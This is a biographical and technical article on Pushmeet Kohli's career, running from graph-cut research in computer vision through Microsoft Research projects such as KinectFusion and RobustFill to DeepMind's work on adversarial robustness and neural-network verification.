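# Pushmeet Kohli: A Career from Microsoft Research to Science Leadership at Google DeepMind

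## From computer science in India to a doctorate in computer vision

Pushmeet Kohli is a computer scientist who works on machine learning and its use in the sciences. His Google Research staff profile lists him as Chief Scientist of Google Cloud and Vice President of Research at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. At DeepMind he leads the AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives Unit, whose best-known product is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

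Kohli earned his undergraduate degree in computer science at the National Institute of Technology in Warangal, India, and interned at Microsoft Research in the United States before graduating. He submitted a doctoral thesis in computer vision at Oxford Brookes University in November 2007, and worked at Microsoft Research for about a decade. He joined DeepMind in 2017 and, according to a 2023 TIME profile, soon set up a team on the safety of machine-learning systems. By June 2019 he was also running DeepMind's science programme.

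### Specifications and energy functions

Kohli trained first in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to state and prove properties of programs, and then in computer vision. A specification states what a system should do. For a program that sorts numbers, it might require the output to contain exactly the input numbers, in ascending order. A tester can check this only for some lists. Formal methods allow a stronger check, called formal verification, which means proving that the program meets its specification for every allowed input, including those no tester thought of.

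Machine learning complicates this because nobody writes the specification out in full. In a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (2019), Kohli described training examples as a partial specification. Ten correct answers give the machine some information about what its trainers want, but they don't determine how it should answer an eleventh question.

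Kohli's doctorate centred on the energy function, a formula that scores each possible labelling of an image, with the best labelling scoring lowest. A labelling assigns every pixel a label from a fixed list, such as "object" or "background". The scores usually come from probabilities, with more likely labels scoring lower, so the labelling with the lowest score is also the most probable.

### From Warangal to Oxford Brookes

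*Pushmeet Kohli*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, confirms his degree from Warangal, a B.Tech. Most of what follows comes from Kohli's own account to Wiblin and Harris. A good teacher of automata theory got him interested in formal methods, and he did some research as an undergraduate. Automata theory studies abstract machines that move between states under fixed rules. It leads naturally to verification, because an engineer can model a program as such a machine and ask whether any sequence of steps ends in a forbidden state.

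Microsoft was then asking computer science departments across India to nominate students for internships, and took perhaps four or five from the whole country. Kohli's department nominated him without his knowledge. He found out when a researcher at Microsoft Research in Redmond, near Seattle, emailed to propose an interview seven or eight hours later, at one or two in the morning Indian time. Half asleep, he answered questions about his work, and sent the interviewer a technical paper he had just written. A letter inviting him to Redmond came a few weeks later.

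Kohli had planned to finish the degree and stay in India. In Redmond he joined a formal methods group that he later ranked among the best in the world, and he spent a long time with it. According to Microsoft Research's *Fueling the Future*, a page that promotes the internship programme through his story, the internship gave him the support and mentoring that got him started. He had not planned to do a doctorate either, but people at the laboratory persuaded him. A Microsoft researcher who was leaving to become a professor then offered him a place he had never applied for.

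Kohli did not name that researcher in the interview, but it was very probably Philip Torr, who fits the description and supervised the thesis. According to his University of Oxford biography, Torr spent six years at Microsoft Research, first in Redmond and then in Cambridge, before taking a chair in computer vision and machine learning at Oxford Brookes. DeepAI's *Philip Torr*, a directory entry and a weaker source, dates the move to 2004. Their earliest joint paper in the thesis's bibliography is from 2005. More tellingly, Kohli (2007), in *Minimizing Dynamic and Higher Order Energy Functions using Graph Cuts*, thanks Torr as the adviser who "made it possible for me to come to England". It is unclear how Torr and an intern in Redmond came to know each other, since Torr had moved to the Cambridge laboratory before leaving Microsoft.

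### How a minimum cut finds the cheapest labelling

When Kohli joined Torr's group, he moved from formal methods to discrete optimisation, the search for the best choice from a finite set. In computer vision, that set can be far too large to check every option. A 640 by 480 image has 307,200 pixels, so assigning each pixel one of two labels gives $2^{307{,}200}$ possible labellings.

The energy functions in the first half of the thesis have the form

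$$E(x)=\sum_i \psi_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)}\psi_{ij}(x_i,x_j),$$

where $x_i$ is the label of pixel $i$. The first sum charges each pixel for its own label. In Kohli's experiments those charges came from the colours of small patches that a user had marked as object or background. The second sum runs over neighbouring pixels and charges pairs that disagree, more heavily when their colours are alike, since a real edge between two similar pixels is unlikely.

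An example with two pixels shows how it works. Suppose pixel 1 has a penalty of 1 as background and 4 as object, pixel 2 has a penalty of 3 as background and 2 as object, and giving the two pixels different labels adds a penalty of 2. The last column of the table shows what happens if pixel 2's background penalty later rises from 3 to 6.

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Cost | Cost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
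| background | background | 1 + 3 = 4 | 7 |
| background | object | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| object | background | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 12 |
| object | object | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 |

At first both pixels are labelled background, for a total penalty of 4. Labelling pixel 2 as object would reduce its own penalty, but the penalty for differing from its neighbour would outweigh that reduction.

A graph cut finds the row with the lowest energy without building the table. It uses a network of pipes with a node for each pixel and two extra nodes, a source and a sink. The pipe from the source to a pixel has a capacity equal to that pixel's background cost, and the pipe from the pixel to the sink has a capacity equal to its object cost. Neighbouring pixels are joined by a pipe in each direction, with the disagreement cost as its capacity. A cut splits the nodes into a source side and a sink side, and its cost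 is the total capacity of the pipes from the source side to the sink side. If pixels on the source side count as object and pixels on the sink side as background, the cost of the cut equals the energy of the labelling. Putting both pixels on the sink side cuts the two pipes from the source, which have capacities 1 and 3, and gives the 4 in the table.

Ford and Fulkerson proved that the smallest capacity of any cut equals the largest flow the network can carry from source to sink, and fast algorithms can find that flow. In the example, one unit can flow through pixel 1 and two through pixel 2. A fourth unit can enter at pixel 2, cross to pixel 1 and leave from there. Both pipes out of the source are then full, so no larger flow is possible and no cut can have a capacity below 4.

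The construction works only under a condition called submodularity. For any two neighbours, the penalties for the two ways of disagreeing must add up to at least as much as the penalties for the two ways of agreeing. Otherwise, some pipe would need a negative capacity. The example meets this condition, since 2 + 2 is more than 0 + 0. Researchers had established all of this before Kohli arrived. Greig and colleagues had used graph cuts on images in 1989, and several papers around 2000 had made them popular.

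### Reusing the last solution

Kohli and Torr's own contribution began with the observation that vision programs often solve nearly the same problem many times, for example on successive frames of a video. When pixel 2's background cost rises to 6, as in the table, the old flow of 4 still fits because the change only widens a pipe. One more unit can now enter at pixel 2 and cross to pixel 1, which fills the crossing pipe and brings the flow to 5. The minimum cut now leaves pixel 2 on the source side and pixel 1 on the sink side, so only pixel 2 is labelled as object. By reusing the old flow, the program has to find only one more unit instead of all five.

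Falling costs are harder to handle, because the old flow may no longer fit. If pixel 2's background cost dropped from 3 to 1, a pipe with room for 1 would be carrying 3. The algorithm then adds 2 to each of the two pipes joining pixel 2 to the source and the sink. Every labelling cuts exactly one of those pipes, so every total rises by 2, the ranking stays the same and the old flow fits again. A similar adjustment repairs the pipes between neighbours, and each repair takes the same short time however large the picture is. Boykov and Jolly had already handled changes in the pixels' own costs in 2001, but the new algorithm could handle changes anywhere in the network.

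Kohli timed the method against the fastest algorithm for such problems at the time. When a user corrected a first result by hand, the older algorithm took 120 milliseconds to compute the new labelling, and reusing the flow cut this to 45. About 30 of those 45 milliseconds were spent rebuilding the search tree, the program's record of where to look for spare capacity. Reusing the tree as well cut the total to 25. The speedup was smaller on video, where the average time per frame fell from 91.4 to 33.6 milliseconds on a sequence of a person walking, and from 188.8 to 78.0 on a larger one of a grazing cow. Both methods find an exact minimum, so the faster one loses no quality, but it saves less time as more of the picture changes.

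Being able to repeat solutions quickly made other problems practical. With Matthieu Bray, Kohli and Torr looked for a person's outline and pose together, which meant solving a new cut for each pose the program tried. In a 2006 paper, Kohli and Torr measured how secure each pixel's label is by forcing the pixel to take a given label and seeing how far the lowest total rises. In the original example, forcing pixel 1 to be object raises the total from 4 to 6, while forcing pixel 2 raises it only to 5, so pixel 2's label is less secure. In one of the thesis's experiments, doing this for all 200,000 pixels took 1.2 seconds, roughly four times as long as a single solution. The code for the reuse method also became public, and Inria's *Efficient Solvers for Multi-label MRFs/CRFs* describes later software by Karteek Alahari, Kohli and Torr that builds on it.

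### Costs on groups of pixels

A program can minimise an energy function perfectly and still draw the wrong outline, because the function left out something its designers cared about. Penalties on pairs of neighbouring pixels have a known fault of this kind. Every stretch of boundary adds to the energy, so the labelling with the lowest energy tends to have smooth outlines that cut off the branches of trees and bushes.

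The second half of the thesis adds penalties on whole groups of pixels. A separate program first divides the picture into segments of similar colour, and the energy function penalises any segment whose pixels do not all take the same label. Since a segment can follow a branch closely, the branch is less likely to be lost. In the first version, which Kohli, M. Pawan Kumar and Torr published in 2007, even one pixel with a different label incurred the full penalty. In one test picture, a segment contained both sky and part of a bird, and the penalty caused that part of the bird to be labelled as sky.

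A softer version recovered the bird by letting the penalty grow with the number of pixels labelled differently from the rest of their segment, up to a limit. With the limit set at a tenth of a 100-pixel segment, three such pixels incur three tenths of the full penalty, and ten or more incur all of it.

Group charges had been impractical because the running time of common methods grew exponentially with the size of the group. Kohli got round this by building on alpha-expansion, an algorithm that handles many labels (sky, bird, grass) by taking one at a time and letting each pixel either keep its present label or switch to that one. Each round is a two-label problem. The thesis proves that the soft group charge fits into the pipe network with at most two extra nodes per group, so a minimum cut still finds the best switch, even with thousands of pixels in a group. This guarantees the best result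 only within each round, and the final labelling may not have the lowest possible total charge. One of the two examiners was Ramin Zabih, a co-inventor of alpha-expansion.

The evidence that group charges improve the labelling is weaker than the mathematics behind them. On one image the share of correctly labelled pixels rose only from 95.8 to 98.7 per cent, but the improvement was easy to see because the corrected pixels lay along outlines. The reference labels for the main collection of 591 images were too rough to judge outlines by, so Kohli and his collaborators relabelled 27 images by hand, at 15 to 60 minutes each, and counted errors near the boundaries. This measure suits the purpose, but the sample is small and the people who proposed the method also drew the reference outlines.

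### The Sullivan prize and the Cambridge post

Kohli's thesis won the 2008 Sullivan prize, as the British Machine Vision Association records in *The Sullivan Doctoral Thesis Prize*. The association awards it for the best doctoral thesis in computer vision completed at a British university. Kumar, also of Oxford Brookes, won the next year. Kohli's thesis was also a runner-up for the British Computer Society's Distinguished Dissertation Award, according to *Dr Pushmeet Kohli*, a profile from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

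Kohli also held a postdoctoral post at Cambridge, but sources disagree about where. Wiblin and Harris place it at Trinity Hall, one of the university's colleges. Other biographies place it at the Psychometrics Centre, which studies how to measure psychological traits, though the Centre for Science and Policy calls him only an "associate" there. Both could be right, since people at Cambridge often belong to both a college and a research centre.

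The doctorate, the Cambridge affiliation and the first work for Microsoft probably overlapped. TIME reports that he spent nearly 11 years at Microsoft before moving to DeepMind in 2017, which would mean he started in about 2006, before he submitted his thesis. The thesis acknowledgements already mention a stay in both Oxford and Cambridge.

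## A decade at Microsoft Research

Kohli, a former Microsoft intern, returned to the company around 2006 or 2007 and stayed until he moved to DeepMind in 2017. He began with computer graphics and vision, and later also worked on game theory and on how to get reliable answers from unreliable workers. By the time he left, he was a director of research working on neural networks that write programs.

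### Posts and dates

The Centre for Science and Policy lists Kohli as a researcher in the Machine Learning and Perception group at Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England. According to a speaker biography for a Caltech conference on AI and science, he also worked at the company's laboratories in Seattle and Bangalore and served as technical adviser to Rick Rashid, Microsoft's chief research officer. He rose to partner scientist and, at the same time or later, director of research in the Cognition group. According to TIME, that group aimed to build AI systems that could do almost every type of task humans can.

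The biographies don't date his separate posts, but the addresses on his papers help to date them. The slides for *KinectFusion* (Newcombe, Izadi and colleagues, 2011) place him in Cambridge in October 2011. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2016) gives his address as Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. A 2017 paper also lists Redmond, so the Cognition post was probably there.

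Kohli spent 10 years at Microsoft according to his Caltech biography, and nearly 11 according to TIME. About ten years passed between his thesis and his move to DeepMind, so TIME's figure may include work he did for Microsoft as a doctoral student. Neither source gives a starting date, and Caltech's figure may just be rounded.

### KinectFusion

Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that one of his first projects at Microsoft Research was in computer graphics, and he worked on graphics and 3D reconstruction for a long time. KinectFusion came out of this period. It builds a 3D model of a room while someone moves around it holding a Kinect, the depth camera Microsoft sold for its Xbox games console. A depth camera records distance rather than colour at each pixel.

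A single depth frame is noisy and shows only the surfaces that face the camera. Merging many frames requires the camera's position for each one, which the Kinect doesn't measure. Newcombe and colleagues handled both problems together. Their system uses each new frame to locate the camera against the model built so far, then adds the frame's measurements to the model.

The alignment uses a method called iterative closest point. The program first places the new depth points as if the camera had barely moved since the last frame. It then pairs each point with a nearby point on the model's surface and computes the small rotation and shift that bring the pairs closest together. The corrected position gives better pairs, so the program repeats the pairing and correction until the position settles. It does this first on a coarse version of the frame, which fixes large errors with little computation,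 and then on finer versions.

To merge the frames, the program divides the room into a grid of small cells. Each cell stores its distance to the nearest surface, positive in front and negative behind, so the surface lies where the values pass through zero. If one frame puts a wall 200.4 centimetres away and the next puts it at 199.8, a cell at 199 centimetres receives the values 1.4 and 0.8, which average 1.1. A cell at 201 receives −0.6 and −1.2, which average −0.9. The values cross zero at 200.1, the average of the two measurements. Later frames go into the same running average, which reduces the noise without making the model larger. In a talk also called *KinectFusion*, Izadi, Newcombe and colleagues (2011) pointed out that even a shaky hand is useful, because small movements give the camera new viewpoints.

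Aligning each frame with the one before it would be simpler, but the errors would add up. If every alignment were off by a tenth of a millimetre in the same direction, one minute at 30 frames a second would misplace the camera by 18 centimetres. Aligning each frame with the whole model limits this drift, because surfaces scanned earlier help locate the camera when it returns to them. Newcombe and colleagues reported that processing time stayed constant on an ordinary graphics card, but only for room-sized scenes. The method also needs surfaces with some shape, because a camera facing a bare flat wall can move sideways without changing the depth frame.

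Kohli is the seventh of ten authors on the paper. The first, Richard Newcombe, was affiliated with both Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, and the others include Shahram Izadi, Jamie Shotton and Andrew Fitzgibbon from the Cambridge laboratory, so the system was a team's work. Kohli later worked on moving subjects, which are harder to capture. SIGGRAPH's history archive lists him on a 2016 paper about hand tracking and on Fusion4D, which captures live performances.

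KinectFusion also brought most of the later recognition for Kohli's work from this period. The Newcombe paper won a ten-year lasting impact award from ISMAR, the symposium on mixed and augmented reality where it had appeared. Kohli also shares a Lasting Impact Award from UIST, a conference on user interfaces, very probably for a companion paper by Izadi, Kim and colleagues (2011), also titled *KinectFusion*. He shares a Koenderink Prize, the test-of-time award of the European Conference on Computer Vision, most likely for a 2012 paper on depth images of indoor scenes that he wrote with Nathan Silberman, Derek Hoiem and Rob Fergus.

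### Kinect's body tracking and a change of method

Kinect also came with software that worked out a player's pose from the depth image. Patent Leaderboard, a site that ranks inventors, lists Kohli with Shotton, Fitzgibbon, Ross Girshick and Antonio Criminisi on a patent for predicting joint positions, dated October 2013. The patent is good evidence that he worked on the problem, but not that he helped invent the tracker in the original product.

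Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that he "was a Bayesian" from his doctorate, and that he thought Kinect's pose estimation was the first time he had considered discriminative learning deeply. A Bayesian modeller describes in probabilities how hidden causes produce the data, then uses the data to infer the causes. In discriminative learning, a large model is trained on many inputs paired with correct answers, here depth images and body positions, and learns to predict the answers directly from the inputs. Kohli said he naturally came to want to combine the two approaches.

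### Combining the answers of unreliable workers

A 2014 paper illustrates the Bayesian approach. Companies pay large numbers of online workers to label data, for example by judging which of two pages of search results is better. Several workers label each item, and the usual way to combine their answers is a majority vote, which treats all workers as equally reliable.

A better method estimates a confusion matrix for each worker, which records how often they give each answer for each true label. Suppose two workers vote "no preference" on an item and a third votes "left". The first two say "no preference" 90 per cent of the time whatever the true label is, so their votes carry no information. The third says "left" 80 per cent of the time when it is correct and 10 per cent of the time when either of the other labels is. If the three possible labels were equally likely before the votes, "left"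 has a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 80 per cent, even though most of the workers voted "no preference".

The trouble is that most workers label only a few items, far too few to fill in such a table. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014), in *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing*, therefore assumed that workers fall into a few communities with similar habits. For worker $k$ in community $m$, and items whose true label is $c$, the model is

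$$s^{(k)}_c \sim \mathcal{N}\big(s^{(m)}_c,\ \nu^{-1}I\big),\qquad \pi^{(k)}_c=\mathrm{softmax}\big(s^{(k)}_c\big).$$

Here $\pi^{(k)}_c$ is one row of the worker's confusion matrix. The softmax function turns a list of scores, $s^{(k)}_c$, into this row of probabilities, which add up to 1. The worker's scores are the community's scores plus some random variation, and a larger $\nu$ keeps them closer together. If someone has voted only four times, always "no preference", the program can therefore estimate their error pattern using that of a whole group that rarely takes sides. It estimates the communities, their members and the true labels together from the votes. It also chooses the number of communities that makes the observed votes most probable.

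The paper tested this on four collections containing nearly 1.37 million labels from 3,948 workers. In the search-results collection, only 19 per cent of workers were accurate or mostly accurate, while 47 per cent nearly always picked a side and 34 per cent nearly always declined to. The strongest competing method was Bayesian classifier combination, an earlier method that estimates each worker's confusion matrix separately. The table shows the new model's largest lead over the next-best method when labels were scarce, then the accuracy of both methods with every label for the test items.

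| Collection | Largest lead, few labels | Earlier method, all labels | Communities, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 8.4% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Search suggestions | 7.5% | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| Tweets about weather | 2.7% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Adult content | 3.9% | 96.4% | 97.6% |

The abstract reports an average gain of 8 per cent, which looks too high because even the four largest leads average only 5.6. With all the labels in use, the community model does better on two collections and worse on two, by two to eight test items. On a score that penalises confident mistakes, its probabilities are no better than the earlier method's on any collection. The model's advantage comes when labels are scarce, which is the case it was designed for.

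Matteo Venanzi, then a doctoral student at Southampton, was the first of the paper's five authors and Kohli the fourth. The others were John Guiver, Gabriella Kazai and Milad Shokouhi. The paper was runner-up for best paper at the 2014 World Wide Web conference, as Venanzi (2014) announced in *WWW2014 Best Paper Runner up*. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) counted it among the models that work well with few or poor labels, but added that most people still used majority voting in practice.

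### Games and personalities on Facebook

Kohli also studied game theory through Research Games, a project with Thore Graepel of the Cambridge laboratory that put strategic games on Facebook to study how people play them. Microsoft Research's blog covered two of the games, Project Waterloo and Doubloon Dash, around the start of 2012. Waterloo was a version of Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. Any fixed division can be beaten. For example, a player who always sends 20 of 100 soldiers to each of five fields loses four fields to an opponent who sends 25 to each of those four and none to the fifth. Kohli, Graepel and Yoram Bachrach also wrote *Personality and Website Choice* (2012) with Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, on how people's personalities relate to the websites they visit. Kosinski and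 Stillwell were at Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre, which probably explains Kohli's own affiliation there.

### RobustFill

By 2017 Kohli was working on program synthesis, which means automatically producing a program from examples or a description of what it should do. Excel already had such a feature, called FlashFill. If a user types "jan" next to "January" and "feb" next to "February", FlashFill finds a rule that fits and completes the column. Its search relies on rules that engineers wrote by hand. In *RobustFill*, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network for this task instead.

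The network writes programs in a small language for editing text. For the months, the right program takes the first three characters and puts them in lower case. The language has about 30 million basic expressions, and a program can string several together, so trying every program is impractical. The researchers had only a few hundred real examples, so they generated random programs, made up random text that each program could process, and ran the programs to get the outputs. They trained the network on 256 million such programs in about a day, using two graphics cards.

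The network reads the inputs and outputs of four examples character by character and writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a function name or a setting. A separate copy of the network processes each example, and the copies pool their results before choosing the next token. When the system wrote only the most likely program, about half of the programs failed to reproduce the examples, so it keeps up to 1,000 candidates as it writes. It drops any candidate whose partial output already disagrees with an example, runs the finished ones, and returns the highest-scoring program that fits all four.

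The examples only partly specify the task, so a program can fit them all and still be wrong. If every name in the examples has two words, "take the second word" and "take the last word" both fit, but they give different results for "Laura Jane Jones". The test therefore used 205 real tasks from Excel spreadsheets. For each task, the system was given four examples, and its program had to get all six of the held-back examples right. RobustFill managed this on 92 per cent of the tasks, against 34 per cent for the best earlier neural system, which Kohli had also co-written. Some of the improvement came from a richer programming language, since about a fifth of the tasks needed a function that the older language lacked.

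Excel's FlashFill also scored 92 per cent, partly because its engineers had developed it on those same tasks. When the researchers added typos to the examples, FlashFill solved only 6 per cent of the tasks. RobustFill still solved 80 per cent, after being retrained on examples with typos and allowed to pick the program that came closest to fitting the examples rather than one that fitted exactly. The typos were random insertions, deletions and swaps of characters, so results with real typos might differ. But *PLANS* (2020) also found that simple rule-based systems break easily on faulty examples.

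The researchers tried a similar network that wrote the answers directly instead of writing a program. It got all six answers right on 53 per cent of tasks, compared with 81 per cent for a comparable program-writing network. A program, unlike a bare answer, can be run on the known examples and rejected if it fails. This check is still much weaker than the formal verification Kohli had trained in. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) notes that purely neural systems of this kind can handle noise but do not guarantee that the program is correct.

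### Colleagues who worked with him again

Jacob Devlin, Jonathan Uesato and Surya Bhupatiraju contributed equally to RobustFill, and Kohli was the last of its six authors. Uesato, then at MIT, later worked with him on safety at DeepMind. In 2016, Kohli had written TerpreT with two other future colleagues, Alexander Gaunt and Nate Kushman. TerpreT is a language in which a programmer writes part of a program and a learning algorithm fills in the rest, a fairly direct attempt at the combination Kohli had wanted. Kushman later worked on AlphaCode, one of DeepMind's later program-writing systems, and Gaunt worked with Kohli on a 2021 paper about the behaviour of electrons.

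Google Research's list of Kohli's papers also includes work with Bachrach and with Ali Eslami, who shared a Microsoft patent with Kohli. Both co-wrote medical AI papers with him in 2023. Rishabh Singh, a co-author of RobustFill and TerpreT, also published with Kohli in 2018 and 2019, though joint papers alone don't show that Singh joined DeepMind.

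## Robust and verified AI at DeepMind

Kohli decided to focus on safety soon after he joined DeepMind in 2017. He told Wiblin and Harris that the work there was on a different scale from anything he had seen before, and that he soon realised how important it was to stress-test such powerful techniques before deploying them. He said the founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, supported this. The team he set up took its approach from software engineering. It treated any behaviour that violates a system's specification as a bug, and looked for ways to find such bugs, remove them through training, or prove that none exist.

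### The team and its names

The team's name changed several times. According to TIME, it began as Safe and Reliable AI. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues called it the Robust and Verified Deep Learning group in a March 2019 DeepMind blog post, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Neural Network Verification*, the abstract of a talk that probably dates from 2021, calls it Robust and Verified AI. By 2023, according to TIME, it had become Responsible and Reliable AI.

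The 2019 post names seven members: Kohli, Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang. Uesato, Gowal and Dvijotham are listed first on the main papers behind the post, and Kohli is listed last on each, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

DeepMind also had a technical safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could in principle handle any intellectual task. Kohli did not lead this team, but he described it as a sister team that worked very closely with his own and shared techniques with it. His team dealt with systems already in use, while the AGI team dealt with problems he expected in a few years, such as whether a much more powerful system would have aims that match people's.

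### Searching for the worst case

A high score on a test set is an average, so it can hide very poor results on particular inputs. In an example from Kohli and colleagues, an image classifier labelled a picture as a three-toed sloth with more than 99 per cent confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, it labelled the picture as a race car, again with more than 99 per cent confidence. Researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example, and they call a method for finding one an attack.

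The quantity they would like to know is the adversarial risk:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)}\ell\big(m_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

For each image $x$ with correct label $y$, this takes the worst error $\ell$ that the model $m_\theta$ makes on any image $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$, then averages over the images. Computing that error exactly is usually impractical, so researchers run an attack and report the worst error it finds. A weak attack therefore makes a model look safer than it is. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) called the difference between the true and measured risk "obscurity".

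Uesato and his co-authors looked for published defences that hid adversarial examples from attacks without removing them. Most attacks use the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's output. Some defences, such as compressing each picture as a JPEG first, leave no usable gradient, but the adversarial examples remain. To find them, the researchers changed all the pixels slightly at random, then changed them the opposite way, and compared the two outputs. Averaging many such comparisons gives a rough gradient for any system.

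| Defence | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (shifts images towards typical ones) | 75% | under 10% |
| Denoising network | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | under 1% |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | 47% |

The denoising network had won a competition for defences, but an ordinary attack was enough to break it when aimed at the denoiser and the classifier together. Adversarial training, which trains a model on the attacker's images, was the only defence in the table to hold up. Against it, the new attack succeeded where the ordinary one had failed on just 0.2 per cent of images. That is good evidence of real robustness, though a stronger attack could exist.

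The team also searched for failures in agents, which are programs that act over time. Random testing is impractical when failures are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a carmaker would need at least 100 million miles of test driving to be reasonably confident that its car crashes less than once in 100 million miles. Rare failures also give a program little to learn from. One simulated humanoid, trained to stay standing, fell only about once in 110,000 attempts.

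The researchers trained a second network on records of the agent's earlier versions, which had fallen far more often during training, to predict the chance of a fall from a given starting position. The tester then draws many starting positions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. In the median case, this took 33 attempts for the humanoid, compared with 110,000 with random testing. In a driving simulator, it took 5 attempts instead of 1,000.

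The same predictions help estimate how often an agent fails. If the tester picks a risky starting position ten times as often as it would normally come up, each failure from there counts as a tenth of a failure. Both uses rely on the finished agent failing in much the same situations as its earlier versions, so the search could easily miss a new kind of failure that appears late in training.

Some kinds of failure had not shown up at all in random tests. Kohli and colleagues describe agents that, on average, matched human performance at finding a goal in a 3D maze. An adversarial search found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents failed to find the goal.

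### Training with interval bounds

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image of a handwritten eight. A standard attack could not make a network misclassify the image, even with 200 steps and ten random restarts, but an exhaustive search found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify it as a two.

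To rule out such cases, a program has to cover every permitted input at once. Kohli explained the idea to Wiblin and Harris using the room they were in, which contained infinitely many points, all enclosed by four walls, a floor and a ceiling. Software verification has long used this approach, called abstract interpretation, so Kohli's early training in formal methods applied directly to neural networks.

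Interval bound propagation is the simplest version. It gives each number in the network a lower and an upper limit and works out new limits layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.2, and two units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The smallest value of $x_1-2x_2$ is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so $h_1$ lies in [0, 0.4]. Similarly, $h_2$ lies in [0.5, 0.8]. The difference $h_2-h_1$ must therefore be at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, whatever the inputs.

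This bound is correct but loose because it combines the largest $h_1$, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.6, with the smallest $h_2$, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.4. Since neither ReLU changes anything here, $h_2-h_1$ is $3x_2$, and its true minimum is 0.3. The method is sound, meaning it never proves a false claim, but it cannot prove some true ones, such as "the difference is at least 0.2".

For a whole layer, the program tracks the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each interval. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns them into $W\mu+b$ and $|W|r$, so the bounds cost about as much as running the network twice. That is cheap enough to compute them at every step of training. For each training image, Gowal and his co-authors gave the correct label the lowest score its bounds allowed and every other label its highest. They then minimised

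$$\kappa\,\ell(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\epsilon),y),$$

where $z$ holds the network's ordinary scores and $\hat z(\epsilon)$ these worst-case scores. Training begins with $\kappa=1$ and $\epsilon=0$, which is just ordinary training. It then gradually lowers $\kappa$ to a half and widens the range of permitted changes. Loose bounds make the second term larger, so training favours networks whose bounds are tight.

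The next table shows the verified error, the share of test images for which no proof rules out a mistake. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Previous best | Interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

These figures come from a slow, more exact solver, but after this training the quick interval bounds did almost as well, giving 8.21 per cent for the larger change on MNIST. At least for larger changes, this is strong evidence against many researchers' assumption that good guarantees needed more elaborate bounds. With a permitted change of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, an earlier method that needed more computation still did better.

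Training for these guarantees greatly reduced accuracy on harder images. On a shrunken version of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labels, the trained network misclassified 84 per cent of unaltered pictures, compared with 49 per cent for an ordinary network. Even with changes of just 1/255, the trained network could be proved correct for only about 6 per cent of pictures.

### Proof by optimisation and duality

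Interval bounds work well mainly on networks trained to suit them, and verifying other networks requires tighter bounds. Kohli had compared methods for this in 2017 with a group that included Philip Torr and M. Pawan Kumar, whom he knew from Oxford Brookes. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) then presented the team's own method.

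The method looks for the largest violation of the specification. In the example, the claim that $h_2-h_1$ is at least 0.2 fails by the amount $0.2+h_1-h_2$. If that amount can never rise above zero, the claim is true. Finding its exact maximum in a large network can take exponentially long, so Dvijotham and his co-authors compute an upper limit on it instead. They let $h_1$ and $h_2$ vary freely within their intervals, but add a term for each equation that ties them to the inputs:

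$$0.2+h_1-h_2+\mu_1(h_1-x_1+2x_2)+\mu_2(h_2-x_1-x_2).$$

The numbers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are called multipliers. Both brackets equal zero in the real network, so for any multipliers, the maximum of this expression is at least the true worst violation. Setting both multipliers to zero gives 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is the interval bound again and doesn't prove the claim. Setting $\mu_1=-1$ and $\mu_2=1$ cancels $h_1$, $h_2$ and $x_1$, leaving $0.2-3x_2$. This is at most −0.1, which proves the claim.

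The search for the best multipliers is called the dual problem. It is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a false low point. A program can also stop at any time and still have a valid bound. Real networks are harder than the example because many of their ReLUs switch between zero and non-zero within the permitted range. Even the best multipliers can then leave a gap, so this method too is sound but incomplete.

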